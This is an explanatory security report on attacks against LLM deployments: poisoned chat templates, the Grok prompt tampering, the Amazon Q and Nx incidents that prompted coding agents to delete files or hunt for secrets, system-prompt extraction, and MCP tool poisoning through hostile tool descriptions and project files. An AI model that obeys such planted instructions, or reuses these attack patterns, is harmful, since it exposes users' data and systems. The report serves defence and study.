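Checks can still help after the template has run. An operator could record the text it produces and look for anything the application didn't supply. BadTemplate's extra sentence would appear in every record, while the GGUF attack would show up only in requests that contain the trigger. A filter on the model's output might catch a known malicious link, though probably not a plausible wrong date. In the browser-use demonstration, a firewall that let the browser contact only the shop and its payment provider would have blocked the theft.

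### Hugging Face's scans and the vendors' replies

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site scans uploads for malware and unsafe data, partly with tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, but the scans raised no warning. Wang and colleagues report the same result for their altered tokenizers. The scanners look for malicious code, but the templates contained only ordinary Jinja2 and some English sentences.

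A user who checks the template on Hugging Face's website may also see the wrong one. In 2025 Fogel found that the site displayed only the template of the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could upload a clean file first and altered ones after it. ciscai's *Chat Template Editor*, an independent tool, similarly warns that the data Hugging Face supplies to other programs comes from an arbitrary GGUF file in the repository and may not match the file the user downloads.

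Pillar reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that it considered this a matter of how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but would take the report into account in future designs. LM Studio answered on 20 June that users are responsible for reviewing models and choosing ones they trust. Neither company had committed to a fix when Fogel and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper.

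Hugging Face is right that its servers were not at fault in the usual sense, since they delivered the files as uploaded. But users need to see a template to review it, and according to Fogel, LM Studio's model search did not display templates.

### Searches for real attacks

Nobody appears to have documented a real attack through an altered chat template. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a scan of about 156,000 public GGUF files that he carried out for the software company Splunk, using data from January 2026. He compared the templates in the files with those shown in their repositories and found no malicious ones. Most of the differences were stylistic or adapted the templates to other programs. He calls the risk "plausible but currently unexploited".

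This is the best evidence available, but Hodgkinson's filtering could have removed a rare malicious template. After removing duplicates and "structural noise", Hodgkinson had roughly 50 unique templates worth inspecting. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports around 2,600 distinct templates on Hugging Face for the same month, though the two may have counted differently because of that filtering. Fogel describes the number of altered templates in circulation as an open question.

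### Ways to check a downloaded template

The simplest check is to extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it with the one the model's developer published. Fogel and colleagues have released a tool that does this and lists every added or removed line. It would expose both kinds of attack, however the attacker disguised the added text. The comparison has to use the downloaded file itself, since the website may show a different template.

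Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical for a platform with thousands of templates, because it would also flag every honest change. It is much easier for a company that uses two or three models, because someone can read the differences once and approve them. Some engines, including llama.cpp, can also load the template from a separate file, so the company could use the developer's original instead of the volunteer's version if the original works with its software.

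Signing would make the comparison more reliable. A digital signature lets a user confirm who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. Fogel wants model developers to sign their templates. Quantization changes a model's weights, so the developer's signature on the original model cannot cover a volunteer's quantized copy. But volunteers can copy a template unchanged, along with its own signature. If a volunteer has to adapt the template, the user must decide whether to trust the volunteer's signature instead. A signature also does not protect against a dishonest signer.

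A reviewer can check the template's logic without an original to compare it against. Fogel and colleagues propose that platforms scan for templates that combine a loop through the messages, a test for a specific phrase in the user's text, and an addition to the system prompt that depends on the test. They say such a scanner would have caught both of the poisoned GGUF files in their evaluation, but concede that a skilled attacker could disguise the pattern. A scanner that required all three parts would also miss BadTemplate, where the template contains no test for the trigger.

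Language models cannot yet reliably replace a human reviewer. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge 40 altered templates five times each, and it never flagged 35 of them. It raised no false alarms on clean templates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better.

Sandboxing restricts what a program can do on the computer that runs it. A sandbox would stop a template from taking over the server, but it would still let the template add a sentence about otters, because templates are meant to add text. Such takeovers have been possible because some engines let templates run arbitrary code on the server. CERT/CC's *SGLang is vulnerable to remote code execution when rendering chat templates* describes this flaw in SGLang, one of the four engines that Fogel and colleagues tested. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, got no response from SGLang's maintainers while preparing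 the notice. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

### Using templates to add safety rules

Operators can also use chat templates for defense. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that remove any role markers a user has typed and label the user's text as untrusted. Unlike a rule in a system prompt, this code takes effect no matter what the user writes. They tested the templates on seven models, using 100 jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training) on each.

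| Setup | Average share of jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|
| No added safety measures | 61% |
| System prompt with safety rules | 67% |
| Safety template | 69% |
| Both | 73% |

The template did only slightly better than a system prompt, which is easier to write and maintain. The results varied between models. The template alone made no difference to Mistral, and Llama refused fewer jailbreaks with both measures than with either one alone. The models answered almost all of the harmless questions in every setup. These templates protect against hostile users but not against a dishonest repackager, who could replace them with his own.

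## Grok and Amazon Q: vendors' own prompts changed without approval

A company that writes its own system prompt and runs its own model doesn't depend on strangers' templates or repackaged model files, but it still has to control who can change its prompts and the software that calls its agents. In May 2025, someone changed the instructions for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, without the required review. Two months later, an outsider inserted an instruction for an AI agent into an official release of Amazon Q, a programming assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

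### Grok's prompt change of May 2025

Users of the social network X can ask Grok questions in public posts. On 14 May 2025, Grok began replying with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even to people who asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

xAI explained the replies the following evening. In its statement, which Gizmodo quotes, the company said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies and core values. The company had reversed it by the time of the statement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

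xAI did not say who made the change or what the new instruction said. Grok recited a supposed version to some users, but models can invent such details. The Decoder (2025) adds that Grok had also questioned the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

According to xAI's statement, someone circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. This suggests that at least one person could deploy a prompt without approval, so the process depended on employees choosing to follow it.

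xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February too, as The Decoder points out. In a now-deleted post, xAI's Igor Babuschkin described an employee who pushed a prompt change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help. Simon Willison reproduces the post. A review process has to stop well-meaning employees as well as malicious ones, and the well-meaning ones are probably more common.

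### What xAI promised, and whether it kept publishing

xAI promised additional checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. It also said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could examine and comment on every change, as IT-Online reports.

Publishing a prompt helps outsiders only if the model receives that same text. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI's account blamed a system prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that this line does not appear in the history of the published prompts, so the public could not have found it by reading the repository. Its absence doesn't show who added it or whether anyone at xAI approved it, so it is not evidence of a second unauthorised change. Willison says xAI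 publishes its prompts manually and recommends updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes into service.

xAI does seem to have continued publishing. xAI still listed the repository on its GitHub page in October 2025, and it was public about a year after its creation, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*. A public repository can still be out of date, so a comparison with a running model is better evidence. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, got Grok 4.1 Fast to describe its instructions and compared the result with xAI's published prompt. The similarity was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. The published text was therefore close to what that model received in January 2026, although this doesn't tell us about the bot on X.

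### Integrity and secrecy

A prompt has integrity if nobody has changed it without approval, and it is secret if outsiders cannot read it. Integrity and secrecy need different measures, though companies often discuss both as "protecting the prompt". Keeping Grok's instructions secret would not have prevented the damage from the May change, which happened without any outsider reading them.

Secrecy can make a loss of integrity harder to detect. When a vendor publishes each prompt as it goes into service, outsiders can notice an odd new line and ask about it. If the prompt is secret, they can only infer a change from the model's behaviour. Grok's odd replies were easy to notice because they had nothing to do with the questions. An instruction to slightly favour one company's products might have lasted much longer.

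Someone who can edit the system prompt of the online shop's support agent controls the shop's refunds, whereas a competitor who only reads it learns the returns policy, much of which is probably on the shop's website anyway.

### How much of a hidden prompt outsiders can recover

Researchers have repeatedly gotten models to reveal hidden instructions. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that does this automatically and reported success on all 41 commercial models they tested. Their definition of success was fairly loose. They did not have the real prompts for most of these models, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar answers.

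Only 2% of the extractions, all from Grok, were word for word. Another 29% were detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general guidelines. A model trained to be helpful and harmless might describe itself that way every time even if it had no system prompt. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Eleven models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one.

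The researchers' tests with known prompts are more informative. They wrote instructions for four models and measured how closely the extracted text matched the instructions in meaning. They also tested two defences, both of which added text to the system prompt.

| Model | No defence | Instruction not to reveal the prompt | Detailed guide to extraction methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
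| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

*Similarity between the extracted text and the real prompt in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. Lower scores mean better protection.*

Telling the model to keep its prompt secret lowered the average score by 6% but slightly raised Claude's. The detailed guide lowered the average by 18%, but it makes every request longer. It is hard to tell how much of a prompt has leaked at a score of 0.5, since prompts for two similar assistants would already overlap somewhat in meaning.

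Long prompts are harder to extract. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction from OpenAI's GPT-4o using 150 prompts, some of about 100 tokens and others of more than 4,000. An existing extraction method did worse as the prompts grew longer, and worse again when the application showed only the model's final answer. The researchers' own method recovered an average of 31% of the important terms, such as tool names and constraints, against 20% for the best older method. Results varied widely from prompt to prompt, and newer models may behave differently.

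A vendor should therefore expect outsiders to learn roughly what its prompt says, even if they don't get the exact text. That can be enough for an attacker who wants to know whether a support agent has a refund limit.

### When a leaked prompt does the most harm

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It argues that the real risk comes from other mistakes that disclosure exposes, not from disclosure of the wording itself.

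One such mistake is putting credentials in the prompt. Suppose the online shop's developer includes the password for the order database so the agent can look up deliveries. A customer who extracts it may be able to log in to the database from his own computer. The shop's refund limit and the model's training can't stop him there, because he isn't using the agent. The developer could avoid this by keeping the password in the tool's code, which can log in without showing it to the model.

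Making the prompt the only access control is also a mistake. OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot has a $5,000 daily transaction limit in its system prompt. If no other software checks the limit, a customer can exceed it by getting the model to make an exception. Reading the prompt tells him which rule to attack, but the bank is vulnerable even if the prompt never leaks, because he could find the limit by trying larger and larger amounts. If the bank's payment system enforces the limit, he gains very little by reading the prompt.

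OWASP's 2026 list extends the same advice to everything the application hides from the user, including tool definitions and retrieved documents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP renamed the entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and now rates its severity from informational to critical, depending on what the exposed text makes possible. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes an attacker who has broken no rule and obtained only the names and parameters of an agent's tools, but can use them to write a prompt injection that asks for a specific tool.

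### The case for confidentiality

There are still good reasons to keep some prompts private. Li, Lin and colleagues tested whether an extracted prompt helps a later prompt injection succeed. In their chatbot tests, the attack's success rate rose by 6.67 percentage points even with the text from the least effective extraction method. The attack messages that used the extracted prompt were also worded differently from those that didn't, which may explain part of the gain. But an attacker who knows an agent's instructions can plausibly write a more convincing imitation of them.

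Vendors also have commercial reasons to keep their prompts secret. They may spend months improving a prompt that a competitor could copy at almost no cost. A shop that screens refund requests for fraud may not want customers to know which details raise suspicion.

Administrators also expect software's privacy settings to work. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026) describes a flaw in Open WebUI, a program for running a chat service. The program sent the administrator's system prompts to ordinary users' browsers, so users could read them without tricking the model. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10.

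This is consistent with OWASP's advice. A vendor can keep a prompt confidential as an extra obstacle, as long as nothing important fails if someone reads it. For a chatbot that answers political questions for many people, the benefits of publishing the prompt seem to outweigh those of keeping it secret. Babuschkin took that view in his deleted post, writing that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do.

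### Amazon Q: from a build token to version 1.84.0

The attack on Amazon Q came from outside the company. AWS offers the assistant as an extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. The extension's source code is in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change through a pull request. Normally, the change becomes part of the product only if a maintainer accepts it.

The attacker found a way around the maintainers. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) and a companion notice from AWS (2025) give the sequence:

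1. The attacker submitted a pull request. CodeBuild, the AWS service that compiles and tests software, automatically ran the proposed code.
2. That code searched the memory of the build environment and found the GitHub token that CodeBuild used to access the repository.
3. The token had permission to write to the repository, so the attacker could use it to commit malicious code without a maintainer's approval.
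4. AWS's release process automatically included the commit in version 1.84.0 of the extension, which AWS then distributed.

AWS cancelled the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It disclosed the problem on 23 July 2025, and the flaw is listed as CVE-2025-8217. The attacker had also extracted the token for another AWS repository, the development kit for Microsoft's .NET platform.

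AWS calls the token "inappropriately scoped", meaning that it had more permissions than it should have. CodeBuild needs some access to a repository, but a build that only compiles and tests code does not need write access. With a read-only token, the attacker could have done little more than copy source code that was already public.

### How an English sentence could act as destructive code

The malicious code ran whenever Visual Studio Code started the extension, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025). It was supposed to call Amazon Q's command-line tool, an agent on the developer's computer that can run commands, and give it an instruction. News reports described the instruction as an order to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

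This attack needed only a sentence in English and a call to an agent that was already there, whereas ordinary destructive software contains the commands that do the damage. The agent's model would have identified the files and cloud services it could reach and generated the commands to delete them. The agent would have been a confused deputy, using access that the developer had given it for other work.

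As with the altered chat templates, a scanner looking for malicious code could easily have missed the sentence. Training a model to distrust web pages wouldn't have helped either, since the instruction would have arrived where the developer's own request normally goes.

Tool permissions could have limited the damage. If the developer's cloud credentials had only allowed reading, the agent could not have deleted anything in the cloud. A rule requiring a person to approve each deletion would also have helped, as long as the program calling the agent could not turn the rule off.

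### A syntax error and a claim of restraint

The attack apparently failed. AWS inspected the code and concluded that a syntax error had stopped it from running. AWS said this prevented any changes to its services or to customers' systems. According to the vulnerability record, the injected code did start when the extension did, but the error prevented it from successfully calling the command-line tool.

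Someone claiming to be the attacker reportedly told journalists that the code was defective on purpose and meant as a warning about Amazon's security. This is compatible with AWS's finding, since the syntax error could have been deliberate.

AWS could tell from the code that the error existed and what it prevented. It has an interest in reporting that no customer suffered harm, but it had distributed version 1.84.0 publicly, so others could check the claim. The vulnerability record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces a public description and reports no tests of its own, so it isn't independent confirmation. Neither source can establish what the attacker intended.

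Nobody can verify the self-described attacker's account of his intentions. Someone whose attack failed because of a careless mistake would have reason to claim that the failure was deliberate. His account also cannot establish that the code was harmless on every machine, which would require testing.

The severity score of 5.1 out of 10 reflects code that didn't work, so it is a poor measure of AWS's release process. The attacker got code of his choice into an official release, and AWS attributed its customers' safety to the syntax error, not to any check of its own.

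### Nx: malware that prompted other companies' agents

A month later, attackers used the same idea in software that did run. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript programs, with 4.6 million weekly downloads from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025, someone published malicious versions of Nx to npm, as Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) reported the next day in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the attacker had stolen Nx's npm publishing token through a vulnerable automated workflow on GitHub.

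When a developer installed the package, the malware ran ordinary code that collected passwords and access tokens and posted them in a new public repository on the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for three AI command-line agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. Snyk explains that if the malware found one, it called the agent with approval checks turned off and prompted it to search the computer for files that might hold secrets.

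Wiz found that the attack had serious effects:

- More than 1,700 users had secrets leaked publicly, including over 2,000 that Wiz or others verified as genuine.
- With the stolen GitHub tokens, the attacker then took over at least 480 accounts and made more than 6,700 private repositories public.
- In a final round, two compromised accounts published over 500 repositories belonging to one organisation.

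Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub removed the repositories that contained them. That share fell to about 5% after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk.

The AI agents contributed much less than the number of victims suggests. About half of the victims had at least one agent installed, and some of those installations lacked working credentials or were otherwise misconfigured. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. One revised prompt presented the search as authorised security testing, which led to more refusals. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because, by default, the tool could read only files in its working folder. In many other cases the agents searched only Nx's own directory and returned harmless files.

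The agents extracted data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz examined about 20,000 files taken this way and found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets. The tokens that opened thousands of private repositories came from the ordinary code.

Wiz suggests that attackers might still prefer an agent because its behaviour is flexible and unfamiliar, which could help them avoid detection. Prompts are also easy to revise, and Wiz found at least three versions in the malicious packages. The low success rate of August 2025 does not reliably predict how a similar attack would perform now, because the models available in October 2026 are considerably better at long computer tasks, though they might also refuse more often.

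The working-folder limit helped because it didn't depend on the model recognising an attack. An approval check that any program on the computer can turn off provides little protection against malware. Companies can reduce the risk by running agents in a separate environment that doesn't contain the developer's private keys.

### Change control for vendor prompts

Most of the ways software companies control changes to code also work for prompts. The vendor keeps the prompt in a repository, requires a second person to approve each edit, and configures the production system to load only approved versions. Without that last step, people can bypass the review. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but someone was able to put a prompt into service without going through it.

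Requiring a second approval for every prompt change can delay the removal of a harmful instruction in an emergency. A company could let one person restore an earlier approved prompt immediately, but still require a second approval for new wording. This would permit xAI's reversal but not the change it undid.

Vendors also need to check the prompt that is running. They can compute its fingerprint, a short value that changes if anyone alters the text, and compare it with the approved version's fingerprint. If the two differ, an alert could go to people who don't edit prompts. The same check would show whether a public repository is up to date, which xAI's manual process did not guarantee.

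Amazon Q needed controls on the automated systems that build and release software. AWS advises its customers not to run automatic builds on pull requests from untrusted contributors, and to remove write permissions unless absolutely necessary. It has also strengthened CodeBuild against memory searches, but warns that code in a build can still reach anything the build environment can. A person should also compare each release with the previous one before it goes out, since a maintainer who saw an unfamiliar commit in version 1.84.0 could have stopped the release. Vendors that use AI agents in their release process have more to check, as the later compromise of the coding agent Cline through a GitHub issue title showed.

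AWS itself released version 1.84.0, so checking its digital signature would not have protected customers. Limiting what the agent could delete would have protected them better. Customers can also wait a few days before installing updates that don't fix urgent security problems. Researchers published their warning about Nx within a day, so a developer who waited three days would probably never have installed the malicious version.

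## Model Context Protocol: tool descriptions and project files that agents trust

The attacker who targeted Amazon Q's users in July 2025 had to get an instruction into an official release. Attackers can reach an agent more easily through the tools and project folders that people connect to it, because the agent loads text from them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to servers that offer tools, data and prompts. People often approve a server or folder only once, though its contents can change at any time.

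### How an MCP connection works

Suppose the online shop's developer connects the support agent to a refund tool from a payments company. The company offers the tool through an MCP server, a program that can run on the shop's computer or on the company's own. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how applications list and call tools. In the shop's case, the steps are:

1. The developer adds the server to the application's settings. For a local server, the settings contain the command that starts it. For a remote server, they contain its web address.
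2. The application asks the server for a list of its tools, and the server returns each tool's definition, including its description.
3. The application places these definitions in the model's context.
4. A customer asks for a refund. The model's output names the refund tool and supplies an order number and an amount, which the application sends to the server.
5. The server makes the refund and returns a result. The application adds the result to the context.

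A server may change its list of tools over time and can notify the applications that use it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the revision of 28 July 2026 requires each list to include how long an application may treat it as fresh. The specification's example is five minutes.

In step 3, the payments company becomes an author of the shop's prompt. It wrote the description to tell the model when and how to use the refund tool, and the application usually includes that text in every request, even when a customer only asks about opening hours. The shop's developer may never have read it, since many applications show the names of connected tools but not their full descriptions.

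A malicious local server can do damage without influencing the model. It normally runs with the same privileges as the application that starts it, so its code can read the user's files directly. The tool description is more useful to an attacker whose server is remote or sandboxed, because the agent can reach data that the server cannot.

### Tool poisoning

*MCP Security Notification* (2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description. The company named Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor among those susceptible. It warned that the attack could expose sensitive data and make a model take unauthorised actions.

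The attack typically presents an extra task, such as opening a private file, as a requirement for using the tool. The tool also accepts an argument where the model can put what it finds. The application then sends the private data to the attacker's server as part of a normal tool call.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tests this method on MCP applications with four attacks of increasing sophistication. The first attack puts a claim in a tool's description that the tool won't work until the model has read two files. One lists the user's MCP servers, and the other is a secret stored in the folder where developers keep login keys. The list is worth stealing because it can contain passwords for the other servers.

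In the shop, the payments company could write in its tool description that every refund must include the customer's last ten orders in a "note" field, supposedly to prevent fraud. The model would look up the orders with one tool and copy them into its call to the refund tool. The company would get purchase records it has no permission to read, and the customer would still get the correct refund. The agent is again a confused deputy. If ordinary code restricts order lookup to the signed-in customer, each refund can expose only that customer's orders.

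This attack works even when every part of MCP functions as designed, though Invariant Labs calls it a "critical vulnerability" in the protocol. The model needs a tool's description to use the tool, and it can't reliably tell useful directions from hostile ones. A software update could make the attack harder, for example by showing users what the application is about to send, but removing the cause would require changing how models use tools.

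Tests of ordinary indirect prompt injection are a poor guide to how well a model resists tool poisoning. The benchmark *MCPTox* (2025) distinguishes tool poisoning, where the attack is in a tool's description, from attacks in the tool's output. A hostile description can influence the model before any tool call, whereas hostile output reaches it only after the tool has been called. When the researchers moved attack texts written for tool output into descriptions, the success rate dropped sharply, and they concluded that tool poisoning needs its own tests. To work in a description, an attack has to look like a normal requirement of the tool, which gives a supplier who knows the tool well an advantage over someone using a generic attack.

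### Changed descriptions and attacks across servers

A supplier can put hostile text in a tool's description from the start, add it after the user has approved the server, or use it to influence another supplier's tool. Each of these attacks needs a different check.

| Attack | How it works | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious from the start | The first description the application receives contains the hostile instruction | Read the full description before connecting the server |
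| Changed after approval | The server sends a harmless description at first and a hostile one later | Compare each new description with a saved copy |
| Aimed at another server's tool | One server's description tells the model how to use a tool from a different server | Read the descriptions of all connected tools together |

A malicious change after approval is hard to notice because suppliers also edit descriptions to add features, fix mistakes and clarify wording that confused a model. The protocol's change notification goes to the application, which may load the new text without notifying anyone. An attacker can therefore offer a harmless tool for months, then edit its description once enough people rely on it.

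In an attack across servers, the application may never call the malicious tool. Suppose the shop also connects a parcel-tracking server whose tool description includes an instruction to copy all refund emails to a "delivery audit" address. The email tool is legitimate, but the model processes both descriptions in the same context and may follow the parcel server's instruction when it writes an email. The mail server would log an ordinary message from the shop, and the parcel server would log nothing.

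Two servers can also offer tools with the same name, such as `search`. Model Context Protocol recommends that applications distinguish them, for instance by adding a server identifier to each name. It warns against using the name that a server gives itself, since two servers may choose the same one. Distinguishing the names helps the application send a call to the right server, but it doesn't stop one tool's description from influencing the use of another tool.

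A tool's risk therefore depends on what else the agent can use. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers illustrated this with Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can make an agent with all three steal data. The maintainers cite a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The hostile text was in the event, so reading the tool descriptions wouldn't have revealed it. The maintainers note that an agent with unrestricted command-line access is exposed with or without MCP. The protocol makes dangerous combinations easier to assemble, because users routinely connect several servers in one session.

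### What the specification requires

The protocol's designers know that tool suppliers can lie. The Model Context Protocol overview tells developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and says applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of the previous November contained the same wording.

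The consent rule is not binding, because its "must" is in lower case and the specification treats such words as binding only in capitals. The capitalised rule, on the page about tools, is that there "SHOULD" always be a person who can refuse a tool call. An application could therefore let an agent call tools without asking and still conform. According to the overview, MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, which leaves enforcement to each application's developers.

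The strictest rule about untrusted text covers annotations, the labels that a server can attach to a tool. An application might let an agent use a tool labeled read-only without asking the user, for example. Applications MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. If a tool has no annotations, the default assumption is that it can change or destroy data. The Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge that an untrusted server can still label a tool read-only and delete the user's files.

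Deciding which servers to trust is difficult. According to the maintainers, most applications trust any server the user has installed. In those applications, the exception for trusted servers covers every installed server, so the rule protects almost nobody.

It is unclear what treating full descriptions as untrusted would involve. An application can ignore a read-only label and ask the user anyway, but if it ignored the description, the model would know little about what the tool does. The application could label the description as coming from an outside supplier, but the model might still follow it.

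Showing the user each tool's inputs before the call is more practical, and the Model Context Protocol checklist for applications recommends it as a way to prevent data theft. In the shop example, a person reviewing the refund request would see ten old orders in the "note" field. This works only if the person reads the whole field and knows that it should be short. When a support agent handles refunds automatically, nobody reviews the request, so the shop would need code that rejects long notes.

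The Model Context Protocol security guide is much stricter about starting local servers. If an application offers one-click setup, it must show the exact, full command, identify it as potentially dangerous, ask for explicit approval and let the user cancel. The guide also recommends running servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges. It has no section on poisoned tool descriptions or descriptions that change after approval.

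According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the one-click rule, users become comfortable running any command labelled as an MCP server and stop examining it properly. Consent alone can't solve this problem, and more frequent prompts could easily make the habit worse.

### Instruction files and server definitions in repositories

Developers share code in repositories, which hold a project's files and their history. A repository can also hold files that a coding agent loads when someone works on the project. Many agents read a file called AGENTS.md, which explains how to build and test the program, and code editors may have their own rules files. These files give the whole team the same instructions, and a new member doesn't have to write any. But anyone who can get a change into the repository can also write part of the prompt for everyone who later opens it.

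In March 2025 Pillar Security described an attack it called the "Rules File Backdoor", in which the attacker uses invisible characters to hide instructions in a rules file for Cursor or GitHub Copilot. The assistant then adds harmful code to its answers, and the developer may accept it as ordinary output. A reviewer reading the file on screen can miss the instructions, although software can easily detect the hidden characters.

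A repository may also contain server definitions, which tell the application which MCP servers the project uses and how to start them. The application directly runs the command in a server definition, whereas the model may or may not follow the text in an instruction file and can act on it only through the agent's tools. Training a model to resist hostile instructions can therefore reduce the risk from instruction files, but it has no effect on the risk from server definitions.

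Developers have long had similar problems with ordinary editor settings. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* lists flaws from 2020 and 2021 in which Visual Studio Code or one of its extensions acted on project files without consent, as well as more recent ones in Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf. The Hacker News (2026) describes a similar pattern in which project settings cause code to run and the trust checks fail.

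### CVE-2026-12957: a project file that started commands

In April 2026, Maor Dokhanian of Wiz found a flaw in Amazon Q that let an attacker run commands through a server definition. Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code automatically loaded these definitions from `.amazonq/mcp.json` in the project folder. An attacker only had to put a malicious definition in a repository and persuade a developer to open the repository, perhaps as a coding test for a job.

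According to Wiz, the attack took four steps:

1. The developer copied the repository to their computer and opened the folder.
2. When they activated Amazon Q, the extension read the project's server definition.
3. The extension ran the command in the definition without asking the developer to approve the server.
4. The command inherited the developer's environment variables and could use any credentials in them.

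For a developer who works with cloud services, these variables might include AWS access keys and session tokens, login tokens for other cloud tools, and API keys. The command could also access the SSH agent, which lets programs log in to remote computers with the developer's keys. Wiz recommends giving such commands only the variables they need.

The command in Wiz's demonstration queried AWS for the identity behind the developer's credentials and sent the response to an outside address, rather than starting an MCP server. The response didn't contain the keys themselves, but it proved that the attacker's command could use them. With suitable permissions, the same access would have let an attacker create new cloud accounts or read private data.

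This did not require a model to follow an instruction, so it was not a prompt injection. A prompt filter would not have detected it, and a model that refused every hostile request would not have prevented it.

Wiz and AWS disagree about how much consent the attack required. Wiz reports that Amazon Q did not check workspace trust, the Visual Studio Code feature that restricts what an editor can do in unfamiliar folders. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) states that the user had to trust the workspace when prompted. If AWS is right, developers who declined were safe, but many would accept because they had opened the folder to work on it. Neither account suggests that developers saw a prompt about the command itself before it ran.

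INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12957* (2026) reproduces the vulnerability record, which also includes the trust requirement. The record rates the severity at 8.5 out of 10 on the newer version of the CVSS scale and 7.8 on the older one. CISA's assessment in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12957* lists no exploitation but a "total" technical impact, which fits a flaw that gives the attacker a great deal of access, but only after a victim opens a folder.

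Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April 2026, and Amazon deployed a fix on 12 May, about six weeks before the public disclosure. Amazon Q now shows an "Untrusted MCP Server" warning before it loads a server from a project, and the developer can inspect the command and reject it.

The fix is in version 1.65.0 of Language Servers for AWS, a component that Amazon Q's extensions share. AWS recommends version 1.69.0 or later, which also fixes a related flaw, CVE-2026-12958. That flaw involved a project containing a link that looked like a local file but led outside the trusted folder. The component normally updates itself, but a customer's network can block updates.

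### What a single approval covers

The new warning in Amazon Q is much better than a folder prompt, which requires users to make a general judgement about the folder's authors. With the new warning, users approving a server can see the command that will run. It is harder to decide how long their approval should last.

Check Point Research found a flaw in Cursor in 2025, CVE-2025-54136. Cursor asked users to approve a project's MCP server definition but didn't ask again if the definition changed. An attacker with access to a shared repository could add a harmless definition, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then substitute a different command, which Cursor would run without a warning.

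Approving the exact command doesn't solve the whole problem either. In an ordinary server definition that Wiz uses as an example, the command names an npm package without specifying a version, so the supplier can publish new code under that name without the command changing. A remote server's supplier can change both its code and its descriptions without changing any file on the user's computer.

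The project folder can also change after a user approves it. Instruction files and server definitions may change each time a developer downloads colleagues' latest changes, and the agent can change files itself. GCVE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon's code editor Kiro, where hostile instructions could cause the agent to write a settings file that ran commands the next time someone opened the folder. The folder could have been harmless when the user approved it. Kiro's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.11 by restricting where the agent can write.

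Approval is more useful when it covers specific contents. An application could save a fingerprint of each tool description, server definition and instruction file the user approves. If one changed, the application would stop using it, show the difference and ask again. For a local server, the definition should also specify an exact package version, so the same command keeps running the same code. These measures would stop the substitution in Cursor and expose a refund tool whose new description asks for old orders.

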